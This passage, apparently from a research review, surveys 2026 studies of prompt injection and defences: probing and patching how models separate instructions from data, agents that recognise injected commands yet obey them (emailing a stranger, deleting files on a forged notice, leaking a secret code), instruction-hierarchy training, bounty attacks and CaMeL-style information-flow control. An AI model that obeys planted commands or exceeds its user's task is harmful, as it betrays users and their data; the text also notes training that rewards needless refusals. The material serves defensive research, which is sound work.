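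### Telling commands from data

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish a command to carry out from the same command given as text to work on. One prompt read "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76." Another put the same command after "Summarize this note:". Each of two models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, received 1,440 prompts, which covered 60 commands and six families of paraphrases, with and without quotation marks.

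A probe could use quotation marks to tell data from instructions, since people often quote the text they want summarized. In the strictest test, the researchers therefore reversed the link between quotation marks and data after training, so that a probe relying on the marks would fail. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

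The models evidently registered which commands they were supposed to carry out. But the opening words of each prompt also show this, so the probe may have detected that the user wanted a summary, rather than anything about the command itself. The probe also worked on paraphrases it had not seen in training, so it did not rely on exact words, but it may still have relied on their meaning.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, shows how easily wording can confound a probe for source. Probes on four open models identified the source format of a text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. In a stricter test on two models, the probes also perfectly separated "I am instructing you" from "I hereby order", two phrases for the same source. The high accuracy could therefore come from differences in wording rather than from a representation of who was speaking.

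### Moving activations between prompts

To find out whether the distinction between commands and data affects what a model does, Yu and colleagues used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on one prompt, the donor, and save the activations at one layer and one token.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, the recipient.
3. At the same layer and the matching token, overwrite the recipient's activations with the donor's, and let the later layers continue from there.
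4. Check whether the output has changed.

The model had to name a tool for each request. A typical donor was "Show me the weather in Reykjavik now" and a typical recipient was "Could you compute 24 plus 76?" If the model names the weather tool after the swap, the activations at that layer can determine the choice.

Replacing all the activations moves everything that differs between the prompts. The researchers therefore also moved only the part along a "role direction" d, which they obtained by subtracting the average activations for data from those for instructions and scaling the result to length 1:

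h′ = h + (d·(h_D − h))d

Here h is the recipient's activations and h_D is the donor's. If the recipient has 2 units along d and the donor has 7, the formula adds 5 units along d and changes nothing else. The table shows the percentage of 100 pairs in which each edit changed Qwen's choice of tool.

| Layer | All activations | Role direction only | Everything except the role direction |
|---|---|---|---|
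| 8, 12 and 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 100 | 82 | 4 |
| 20 | 100 | 96 | 6 |
| 22 | 100 | 98 | 7 |

Probes could read a command's role before layer 18, in layers where editing it changed nothing. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model can register the role well before it affects the model's actions.

The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than the table suggests. Both prompts in a pair are genuine user requests, so both should contain about the same amount of "instruction". If the direction represented only role, swapping it should have changed little. Since the swap redirected nearly every choice, the direction must also carry information about which tool to call, at least in the later layers.

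Tests on real attacks support the same conclusion. The researchers reduced the role component while models performed AgentDojo tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. On Llama, attack success fell only from 32.5% to 31.6%, and using a random direction instead had about the same effect. Using a different direction, which they computed by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones, lowered it to 19.5%. That direction contains everything that differs between obeying and resisting, so its success is weak evidence about the role of sources.

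The role direction predicted which attacks would succeed. Without further training, it separated 96 hijacked runs from 96 resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.817 at layer 12 and 0.835 at layer 24. If models always registered injected commands as data and obeyed anyway, the two groups should have scored alike on this direction. Like the user score in the role-confusion experiments, the role direction predicted success but did not reliably control it.

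### Two meanings of "role"

In the role-confusion experiments, a role is the tag around a piece of text, whereas Yu and colleagues define it by whether the user's task authorizes a command. All their sample commands appear in a user's message, under the same tag, so their probes measure something closer to a command's authority than to the channel it came through.

A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. It may understand that it is supposed to summarize a note, yet still mistake a line on a web page that imitates the user for a new message. The notes about adding 24 and 76 did not imitate the user, so the high scores show that models can keep commands and data apart when nobody is trying to deceive them. The role-confusion experiments measured how models respond to deception, so to that extent the two sets of results agree.

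Models' representation of authority also seems partly independent of the source. Yu and colleagues compared instructions and data across three external sources. When they removed the directions that identified the source from Qwen's activations, the AUROC for distinguishing instructions from data fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. But they had less success controlling behaviour across sources. They computed a direction by comparing instructions with data in artificial tool outputs, and using it cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 85.2% to 15.4%. It hardly affected attacks through Slack or the agent's saved memory.

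### Predicting which side wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who found a readable signal in models that sided with the user, studied open conflicts rather than disguised ones. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requests, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain English, and put one request in the system message and the other in the user's. Without a conflict, all eight models followed at least 94% of the requests. With one, the rate at which they followed the system message ranged from 96% to 10%, and the lowest rate was for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

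Llama followed the first of two requests 29 percentage points more often when both were in the user's message than when the first was in a system message. This could mean that Llama distinguished the two roles and favoured the user. It could also be an effect of splitting the requests into separate messages. Laddha and colleagues found that such splitting weakened the first instruction in all 14 of their models.

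Before Llama wrote anything, a probe on its activations predicted with 97% accuracy which of the conflicting requests it would follow. Much of this was predictable from the prompt alone, since a classifier given only which requests conflicted, how they were phrased and which role each came from reached 80% accuracy.

Predicting which instruction a model will follow is different from identifying the source of each instruction. A model about to write JSON has to be in a different state from one about to write prose, whatever it has registered about who asked for which, so even a model that had completely confused the speakers could have activations that predict its answer. The signal was also rather specific to the category of conflict. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category averaged 50% on the others, no better than guessing.

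The researchers then tried to change the outcome in four of the conflicts. They trained a probe for each, averaged the four directions, and added the average to Llama's activations at layer 12. Excluding garbled replies, the share that followed the system rose from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16%, so the most accurate probe was a poor guide to what controls the model.

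Even the 53% somewhat overstates the control. Steering improved the replies in six of the eight arrangements of the four conflicts but hardly at all in the other two. Some apparent successes were accidental. In one prompt, the system message required the present tense and the user wanted the past. Steered at a slightly lower strength, Llama answered in the future tense with "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money", and the automatic checker counted that as obeying the system.

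### Early detection and late commitment

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the point at which a model commits to obeying an attack. They told Qwen3-4B to act as a customer service agent and discuss only the company's products, then sent it 300 messages, some harmless and some with commands to abandon that job. When the model obeyed an attack, they repeated the run and replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with their average from runs in which it had resisted.

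A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless messages with at least 80% accuracy at all 36 of the model's layers. But replacing the activations had little effect up to layer 18, and at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. In four other models, with up to 32 billion weights, attacks were also detectable at earlier layers than those where the intervention worked. The intervention worked best between 63% and 91% of the way through the network.

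The researchers also checked that the effect did not come simply from disrupting the model. On prompts where the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, the replacement raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93%, whereas a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%.

The signal at layer 1 seems to consist largely of telltale words, so it does not show that the model understands the attack there and then gives in at layer 24. A detector at layer 1 caught only 13% of attacks that replaced letters with digits, as in "1nj3ct", while one at layer 24 caught all of them. If the model registers anything about an attack's meaning, it apparently does so later, closer to the layers where it commits to a response.

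The model also had little chance to mistake the source in the main experiment. The attacks were in the user's message, so the command did come from the user. The model had to choose between the company's rule and the user's wish, which is a question of authority.

The evidence is weaker for commands inside documents. In a test on 600 retrieved texts, the replacement made the model resist 43% of the time, no more often than a random change. A smaller test, using activations from cleaner attacks, reached 95%. On two public collections of more varied attacks, the best rate was about 12%. Wen and colleagues also found much weaker effects in agents and reasoning models, where the commitment may be spread over many tokens. The late commitment point they describe is well established for small models in short chats, but not for agents like Comet.

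### Signals in agents under attack

The broadest evidence on agents comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes on the hidden states of eight models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on new attacks, tasks and system prompts.

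Hijacked models still contain clear evidence that something in the tool result is an injection. The researchers had another model rewrite injections until they succeeded, then tested the original probes on the successful runs. The probes' AUROC was 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma 4 31B.

Much of this evidence may reflect the text rather than a judgment by the model. When Qwen3-8B processed transcripts from other models, its probe detected the injections about as well as each model's own probe did. Qwen3-8B was only reading those transcripts, so the signal cannot depend on how the attacked model interpreted the command. An injected command also differs in wording from ordinary tool output, regardless of who the model thinks is speaking.

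### What models write before they obey

A model's written reasoning can show more directly that it recognizes an injection. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had detected it.

| Reasoning and action | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the risk but did not defend against it | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not mention any risk | 196 | 30.9% |
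| Recognized the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

The largest group fits the idea of a model that registers the source and obeys anyway, but it counts individual steps, not completed hijackings. Steps in the last group reportedly predicted with 93% precision that the attack would eventually fail, and they made up 48% of all steps from failed attacks. These figures imply that about 140 of the other 494 steps also came from failed attacks. GPT-5.4 was given only the reasoning and action at each step, without the user's request or the tool result, so it could not always determine whether an action served the attacker. The sample also covers only one small model in two of the hardest test settings.

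When the probe detected a risk, Dong and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a few sentences stating that the model had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. Attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. They see this as closing a gap between knowledge and action. But the inserted sentences also identified the source of the danger, so they would have helped a model that had not detected it.

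The remaining failures are clearer examples of a model registering the source and obeying anyway. In a further test of 4,260 runs, 108 attacks succeeded even though the model's reasoning began with the warning. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The model chose Breizh Café in its reasoning and said it would provide the details. It then sent an email to a stranger's address, as the injection had asked.

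#### A claim that did not hold up

Leong's work gives reason for caution about inferring from a model's words that it has recognized a forgery. It tested agents that could delete files and whose saved memory contained a forged notice ordering a cleanup. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini, when asked to examine its context first, recognized the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%.

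The recognition score came from a keyword search. In a repeat of the experiment with full records, the model deleted the files in all 150 trials. The keywords again appeared in every response, but mostly in sentences such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". Two other models judged the responses, and they never both classified the same response as treating the notice as forged. Leong withdrew the original interpretation in October 2026.

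In a new experiment with ten models, those that voiced suspicion usually did not delete the files. After a request to examine the context, the models deleted the files 509 times, and only 25 of those responses (about 5%) also expressed doubt about the notice. Many of the 25 were identical. Under one version of the request, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted the files in six, none of which included doubt. Under a longer version that also told it to proceed with the user's request, it never expressed doubt and always deleted the files.

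The models also obeyed a colleague who claimed no special role. Leong stored a casual request in which the colleague explained that the directory held old scratch files. All ten models acted on it in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six did so more often than they obeyed the forged notice. The models did not need to mistake the colleague for an administrator to obey. They may have judged the request reasonable, and nothing in the system message forbade deletion.

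#### Where the reasoning goes wrong

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) traced such failures through the models' reasoning. A model can overlook a relevant instruction, choose the wrong one to follow, or choose the right one and then write a response that violates it. They tested three models on conflicts between system and user messages, with up to eight harmless exchanges in between.

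The main failure varied across models and types of rule. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly chose the wrong instruction when the conflicting messages were close together, and increasingly overlooked the system's instruction as the distance grew. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose the right instruction but then failed to follow it. One system message in these tests gave a secret code, "noragrets", and forbade the model to reveal it. When the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in the reply.

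In another test, the system message told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for the previous reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When the researchers asked it directly whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it was almost always right, regardless of the number of exchanges. So Gemma could find and compare the two instructions, but a direct question may prompt a check that it does not make on its own.

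The researchers also built a monitor that added an explicit warning to the model's context whenever it detected a conflict, then let an attacker keep revising its messages. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had warned the model, and the model broke the rule anyway.

### How much a source counts

A model may also register the source of a text but give it too little weight. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 450 tasks in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. For example, an agent might have to email a contract to Alice when a trusted directory gives one address and another piece of text suggests a different one. The researchers kept the second text the same and changed only a written label that marked it as trusted or untrusted.

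A competing suggestion labelled as trusted lowered the models' support for the correct action by 2.08 on a log-odds scale, while the same suggestion labelled as untrusted lowered it by 1.10. The models clearly registered the label, since the untrusted label roughly halved the effect, but under the task's rules an untrusted suggestion should have had no effect. The remaining influence was usually too small to matter, and changing the label altered the action in only 5.4% of these conflicts. Liao and colleagues used written labels instead of role tags, so the result shows how models use a source that is explicitly stated.

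#### Position, role and declared priority

Laddha and colleagues collected nearly 1.9 million replies to find out what determines which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict. In one trial, Qwen3-8B followed an instruction in a tool's output to write field names in capitals with underscores, even though the system message specified camelCase and the user asked for kebab-case.

The strong advantage found for the first of two instructions in the same message has little to do with knowing who is speaking, because an instruction's position in a message does not show who wrote it.

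Their most surprising result was that, on tasks with tools or files, a policy worked less well in the real system message than as labelled text in a user message. This held for every model, but the role may not be the cause. Chat software puts the descriptions of the available tools into the system message, so the real policy sat beside them, while the labelled copy came after them. The disadvantage disappeared on formatting tasks, which used no task tools. On those tasks, putting the policy in the real system message improved results for the two gpt-oss models by 11 to 14 percentage points.

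The researchers also gave each instruction a number and told the model that the lowest number wins. This makes the source much easier to identify, because the rank is written next to the instruction. The table shows how often four models followed the higher-ranked instruction, as a percentage of replies that followed any of the instructions. All four models reasoned before answering.

| Model | System policy over a later instruction | User over tool output | Lowest number wins |
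|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 17 | 59 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35 | 66 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 65 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76 | 69 | 94 |

Qwen3.5-27B applied a ranking almost perfectly when the prompt stated one, but followed the system's policy in only about a third of conflicts. Because the model can rank one instruction above another, it either did not register which instruction had the system role or did not treat that role as a reason to prefer it. The near-perfect score excludes replies that followed neither instruction, and counting those as failures lowers it to 87% when there are only two ranks.

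The middle column is the closest to prompt injection, and a 59% to 69% preference for the user is weak protection. But the tool in these tests read a configuration file, and an agent might have good reason to follow the settings in it. The models almost never mentioned the conflict, whichever instruction they followed. At most 2.9% of replies to two-way conflicts did so, which leaves users unaware that the model has dropped an instruction.

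### How much hijacking poor perception explains

No study has measured what share of hijackings begins with a mistake about the source, and the closest available estimates differ widely. When the imitation attacks by Edelman and colleagues succeeded against two open models, the models always misattributed part of the tool output, so mistakes about the source could explain every case of that kind.

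In Leong's experiment, the models expressed doubt in 5% of the deletions, so they may have been fooled by the notice in as many as 95%. The true share is probably lower, because a model can recognize a source without mentioning it, and the colleague's request shows that models will act on a note that claims no authority.

Dong and colleagues' results put a lower ceiling on how much poor perception could explain. Of the 494 steps in which Qwen3-8B did not clearly defend itself, it had recognized the risk in 298, or 60%, which leaves at most about 40%. That figure is also uncertain, because a model may write that a tool result looks risky and still mistake one line of it for the user's.

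Poor perception therefore seems to explain most hijackings by skilled imitation, but perhaps less than half of those in which a small agent reads a more ordinary injection. This supports premise 5, which is limited to "many" injections, but it would not support a claim that nearly all hijacked models have mistaken the speaker.

In some of the remaining cases, the model gives an untrusted source too much weight or fails to carry out its own correct decision. These can fit the thesis as failures to use information about the source. In others, the model follows a stranger's request because it seems reasonable and no rule forbids it. That is a judgment about authority, which better source tracking might not change.

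## Training and building models to separate sources

When a prompt numbered its instructions by rank, Qwen3.5-27B almost always obeyed the higher-ranked one, but it often ignored the ranking of roles. Instruction-hierarchy training is meant to make models apply the ranking of roles as reliably. Other researchers have changed how a model represents each token, or moved source tracking into ordinary software outside the model.

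### Teaching a ranking by example

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's first version of this training, which taught models to rank instructions by source, from system messages at the top to tool output at the bottom. A lower-ranked instruction can still be one the model should follow. For example, if the system message sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks for answers in Spanish, the chatbot should agree because the request fits the developer's purpose. But if the user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should ignore the instruction or refuse.

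The researchers therefore needed two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they had a model write a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, then split it into parts and put the parts in different roles. They trained the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If a search result contained a planted command, the correct reply was the one the model would have given without that command.

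The planted commands came from a second model, which was trained with rewards for misleading the first. The training also treated every instruction in a search result as a conflicting one. This rule is easy to teach, but a model that applied it to all outside text could not help a user who said "follow the steps in this file".

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same training without them. The model trained on the examples was 63% better at defending against attempts to extract the system message, and up to 34% better at resisting kinds of attack left out of its training. However, it more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

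### Training against a persistent attacker

OpenAI's newer method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong. A model that ranks the instructions correctly may still break a rule because the task is too hard. A grader that is itself a model makes mistakes. The model in training may learn to refuse everything because refusals earn a high score.

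Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, designed a set of training tasks to avoid these problems. They first defined the correct behaviour exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, starting with the highest-ranked role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message requires the word "kiwi" in every reply. If the user asks for a poem, the model can follow both instructions, so it should write a poem containing the word. If the user forbids the word, the model can't follow both and should disregard the user's instruction.

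Training then works as follows:

1. Before training starts, a model writes a high-ranked instruction, a blank for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks whether a reply obeys the high-ranked instruction. The researchers test each program on replies that should pass and replies that should fail.
2. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the blank and tries it on the current version of the model. It sees the score and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
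3. The model in training writes several replies to the attacker's final message, and the program scores them.
4. Training makes the passing replies more likely. The attacker's own weights never change, but it has to find harder messages as its opponent improves.

Some training tasks include requests that only look forbidden. For example, the system message might say that a password is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. When the model was trained without these tasks, its average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7% instead of 94.1%, but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A higher robustness score can therefore come partly from refusing more often.

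#### What improved

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives scores in percent, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84 | 95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| Injections, OpenAI's internal set | 44 | 100 |
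| Injections and role conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |
| Science questions, GPQA Diamond | 83 | 83 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |

With a safety policy in the system message, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained as helpful as before. This fits the purpose of the training, since an unsafe request from a user conflicts with a policy from a higher role. The other benchmarks measure refusals, mathematics and users' preferences, but not fabrication or grounding.

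The perfect score on OpenAI's internal injection set was measured on a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can see an attack fail and try another.

#### People who keep trying

Guo and colleagues therefore hired 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. Each person worked on up to ten combinations of a model and a type of task. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 per combination.

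| Model | Attempts per task | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor checking replies | 43 | 7.1% |

Training cut the success rate by about two thirds, even though people tried harder against the trained model. But these rates seem to count one person's work on one task, and the researchers usually gave the same combination to 17 people. If each of the 17 had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some types of task are harder than others. Still, whether anyone succeeds matters more to a company with thousands of potential attackers than the average person's chances do.

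The people attacked tasks like those the model had trained on, such as keeping a PIN secret, rather than agents reading web pages. So the 11.7% is not a success rate for prompt injection, and the gap between it and the perfect injection score is not due to persistence alone. In a separate test, the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished version of GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate kept rising, though a monitor slowed the rise.

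GPT-5-Mini is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, but the imitation attack by Edelman and colleagues shows that newer models still have the problem.

### Whether training teaches roles

In both of OpenAI's methods, the hostile text always appears in the lower-ranked role, so a model could do well by recognising attacks instead of roles.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* tested this by varying where the hostile text appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues. Their test prompts had a system message telling the model to decline certain requests, such as for specific investment advice. They then added a sentence to either the user's message or the end of the system message, telling the model to ignore these constraints.

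| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user's message | Refusals with the sentence in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The fine-tuned model behaved almost identically in the two cases, so the training had made it less sensitive to roles. Its refusals in the last column are not clearly wrong, because a system message that sets a rule and then cancels it contradicts itself. Even so, a high score for resisting users' attacks is evidently a poor measure of whether a model can identify them as coming from a user.

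#### Two stand-ins for the role

To find out what models learn instead, the researchers trained Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on about 2,300 examples without attacks. In each, the user's text could be read as material to work on or as a request. In one, the system message asked the model to predict whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply was "Hypothetical". The researchers then tested the model on attacks against a password checker, which it could not resist by remembering attacks from this training.

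The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 10% to 90% on one set, but only from 4% to 33% on two others. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's replies hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions in whichever role they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training raised the share resisted on the two weaker sets to 96% and 72%.

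The new version relied on a different stand-in, position, and gave the most authority to text near the start of the context. In one test, it resisted every attack when the password rule came first. It resisted fewer than half after the researchers put general sentences before the rule, such as "You are an AI assistant", which are common openings in real system messages. Adding empty tokens, or just changing the numbers that encode each token's position, also weakened the rule, so the cause was the rule's distance from the start, not the meaning of the added sentences.

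Edelman and colleagues, too, saw models swap one shortcut for another when trained on misleading role cues. *The Illusion of Role Separation* predicts that patching shortcuts one at a time would never end, so it tries to strengthen the genuine mark of each role.

#### A gap between the roles

Language models receive a position number for every token. If the system text ends at position 8, the user's text normally starts at 9. The researchers added a gap of d to the position of every user token:

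new position = old position + d

With d set to 512, the user's text starts at position 521. The tokens within each message stay in the same order. Unlike a role tag, the gap separates every token of the user's text from the system's. The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted after training on the original examples, without swaps.

| Attack set | Llama | Llama with gap | Gemma | Gemma with gap |
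|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33 | 62 | 70 | 92 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The examples were the same in both conditions, so the clearer mark accounts for the difference. Training the ordinary role tags more intensively had little effect on Llama. These results support premise 3, since the models relied less on misleading cues once the genuine cue was stronger.

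The gap alone was less effective than the swapped examples, which had raised Llama's scores on the two TensorTrust sets to 96% and 72%. The researchers also tested only two roles in a fixed order. It is unclear how a single gap would extend to an agent's context, which switches many times between the user, tools and the model itself.

### Marking every token

A more direct approach is to put the role into each token's representation. The first step in a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally, the word "delete" has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or a web page. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, added a second list that depends only on the role:

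x = e(token) + s(role)

During training, the model learns a separate list of numbers, s, for each of system text, users' text, outside data and its own output. Outsiders cannot forge s, just as they cannot forge a reserved role tag. Wu and colleagues report that average robustness improved by up to 15.75% on a benchmark of indirect injections and by up to 18.68% on one that also included attacks by users.

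Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotated the embeddings of data instead of adding to them. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turned every pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Instructions keep their original embeddings. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, so data tokens keep the same relations to one another, and the method adds no weights to train. The researchers then fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion weights on ordinary instructions that included no attacks.

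To measure how well the models separated instructions from data, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction in one or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the unrelated instruction only when it appears among the instructions. GPT-3.5 failed this kind of swap. Rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary models, in which special tokens and a written explanation marked the data.

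The next table gives attack success rates for planted instructions in percent, averaged over the six models. Lower is better.

| Attack set | Ordinary | Added role embedding | Rotated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| BIPIA, code | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| StruQ, first set | 46 | 46 | 28 |
| StruQ, second set | 45 | 51 | 36 |

The averages combine very different results across models. On the second StruQ set, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 and Mistral, while one version of Llama 2 became more vulnerable. The added role embedding also did much worse here than in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so its benefit seems to depend on the model and the training.

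Probe results suggest that rotation worked better because it kept instructions and data more distinct in later layers. With either method, a probe on the embeddings could perfectly separate the two. In later layers, the separation for added embeddings fell to about the level of an ordinary model, but with rotation it remained higher. Marking the source at the input therefore does not guarantee that the distinction will last through the model's later layers.

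#### Changing only the mark

Zverev and colleagues also tested for causation. They gave instructions planted in data the unrotated embeddings that normally mark instructions. The words and their positions stayed the same, but the model carried out the planted instructions almost twice as often. The steering experiments on role confusion had not produced such a clean result.

The experiment shows that the mark affects whether the model obeys a piece of text. However, the mark in ASIDE separates text to carry out from text to process and does not identify the speaker, so the experiment cannot show whether obedience depends on who seems to be speaking.

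ASIDE distinguishes only two roles, and the researchers tested it on single exchanges with fixed attacks. The software also has to know each token's role beforehand, so it would still mark a pasted email as the user's own words.

### Tracking sources in software

Even the best of these models still obeyed some planted instructions. A different approach is to assume that a model can be fooled and to limit what happens when it is. The best-known design is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, which divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting:

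1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the channel's messages with a label that records where they came from and who may read them.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The address inherits the label of the messages.
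4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the label against a policy and allows or blocks the action.

A command planted in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. That address would look normal, so the policy checks where the address came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such defences, notes that data can cause harm through what it influences as well as through what it contains.

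#### The cost of strict rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured the cost of a similar system called FIDES. It hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it under a variable name. Labels spread by a simple rule. If 0 means trusted and 1 means untrusted, then a value y that a model produces from inputs x₁ to xₙ has the label

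label(y) = max(label(context), label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. The table shows results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The last four columns give the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
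| Ordinary, with policy | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Both agents with a policy stopped every attack that the researchers counted as real after checking the results by hand. This is a stronger result than a perfect score for a trained model, because the software blocks a forbidden action no matter how the attacker words the command or how many times they try. But FIDES completed only 50% of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A better planning model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

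The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that an AgentDojo attack targets as untrusted, so no attack could come through a field labeled trusted. Developers of a real product don't know in advance which fields attackers will target, so they must decide which sources to trust.

Some of the lost tasks show a limit of the approach. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of these, as its policy required. The user had given the file some authority, but the label recorded only that the file was untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a person can approve such steps, which supplies the missing judgment but adds interruptions.

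#### Labels that spread or disappear

Strict labels also tend to spread until they cover nearly everything an agent does. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" among agents that share a task. Once an agent had handled sensitive data, all its later actions counted as sensitive. Direct links between agents slowed the spread, because fewer agents had to pass on data they did not need. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

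No arrangement prevented the spread entirely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels. Whoever removes a label must still make the difficult decision about whether the text is harmless.

The opposite problem occurs when a label gets lost. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read job applicants' details from a database, another summarized them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. A command planted in the database therefore gained a user's authority, and the third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. This is the same mistake as with the pasted email, except that the software made it.

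The researchers' solution sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and 0.0% with the new method. Since separate protection already stopped nearly all attacks, lost labels probably caused few failures on this benchmark, though the three connected agents show that such failures can occur. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the new method, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

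#### False information inside a safe plan

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is harder to protect, because its next step depends on what appears there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a long program in advance, with branches for cookie banners, failed clicks and other likely events. A second model identified which case applied from the screen. The protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

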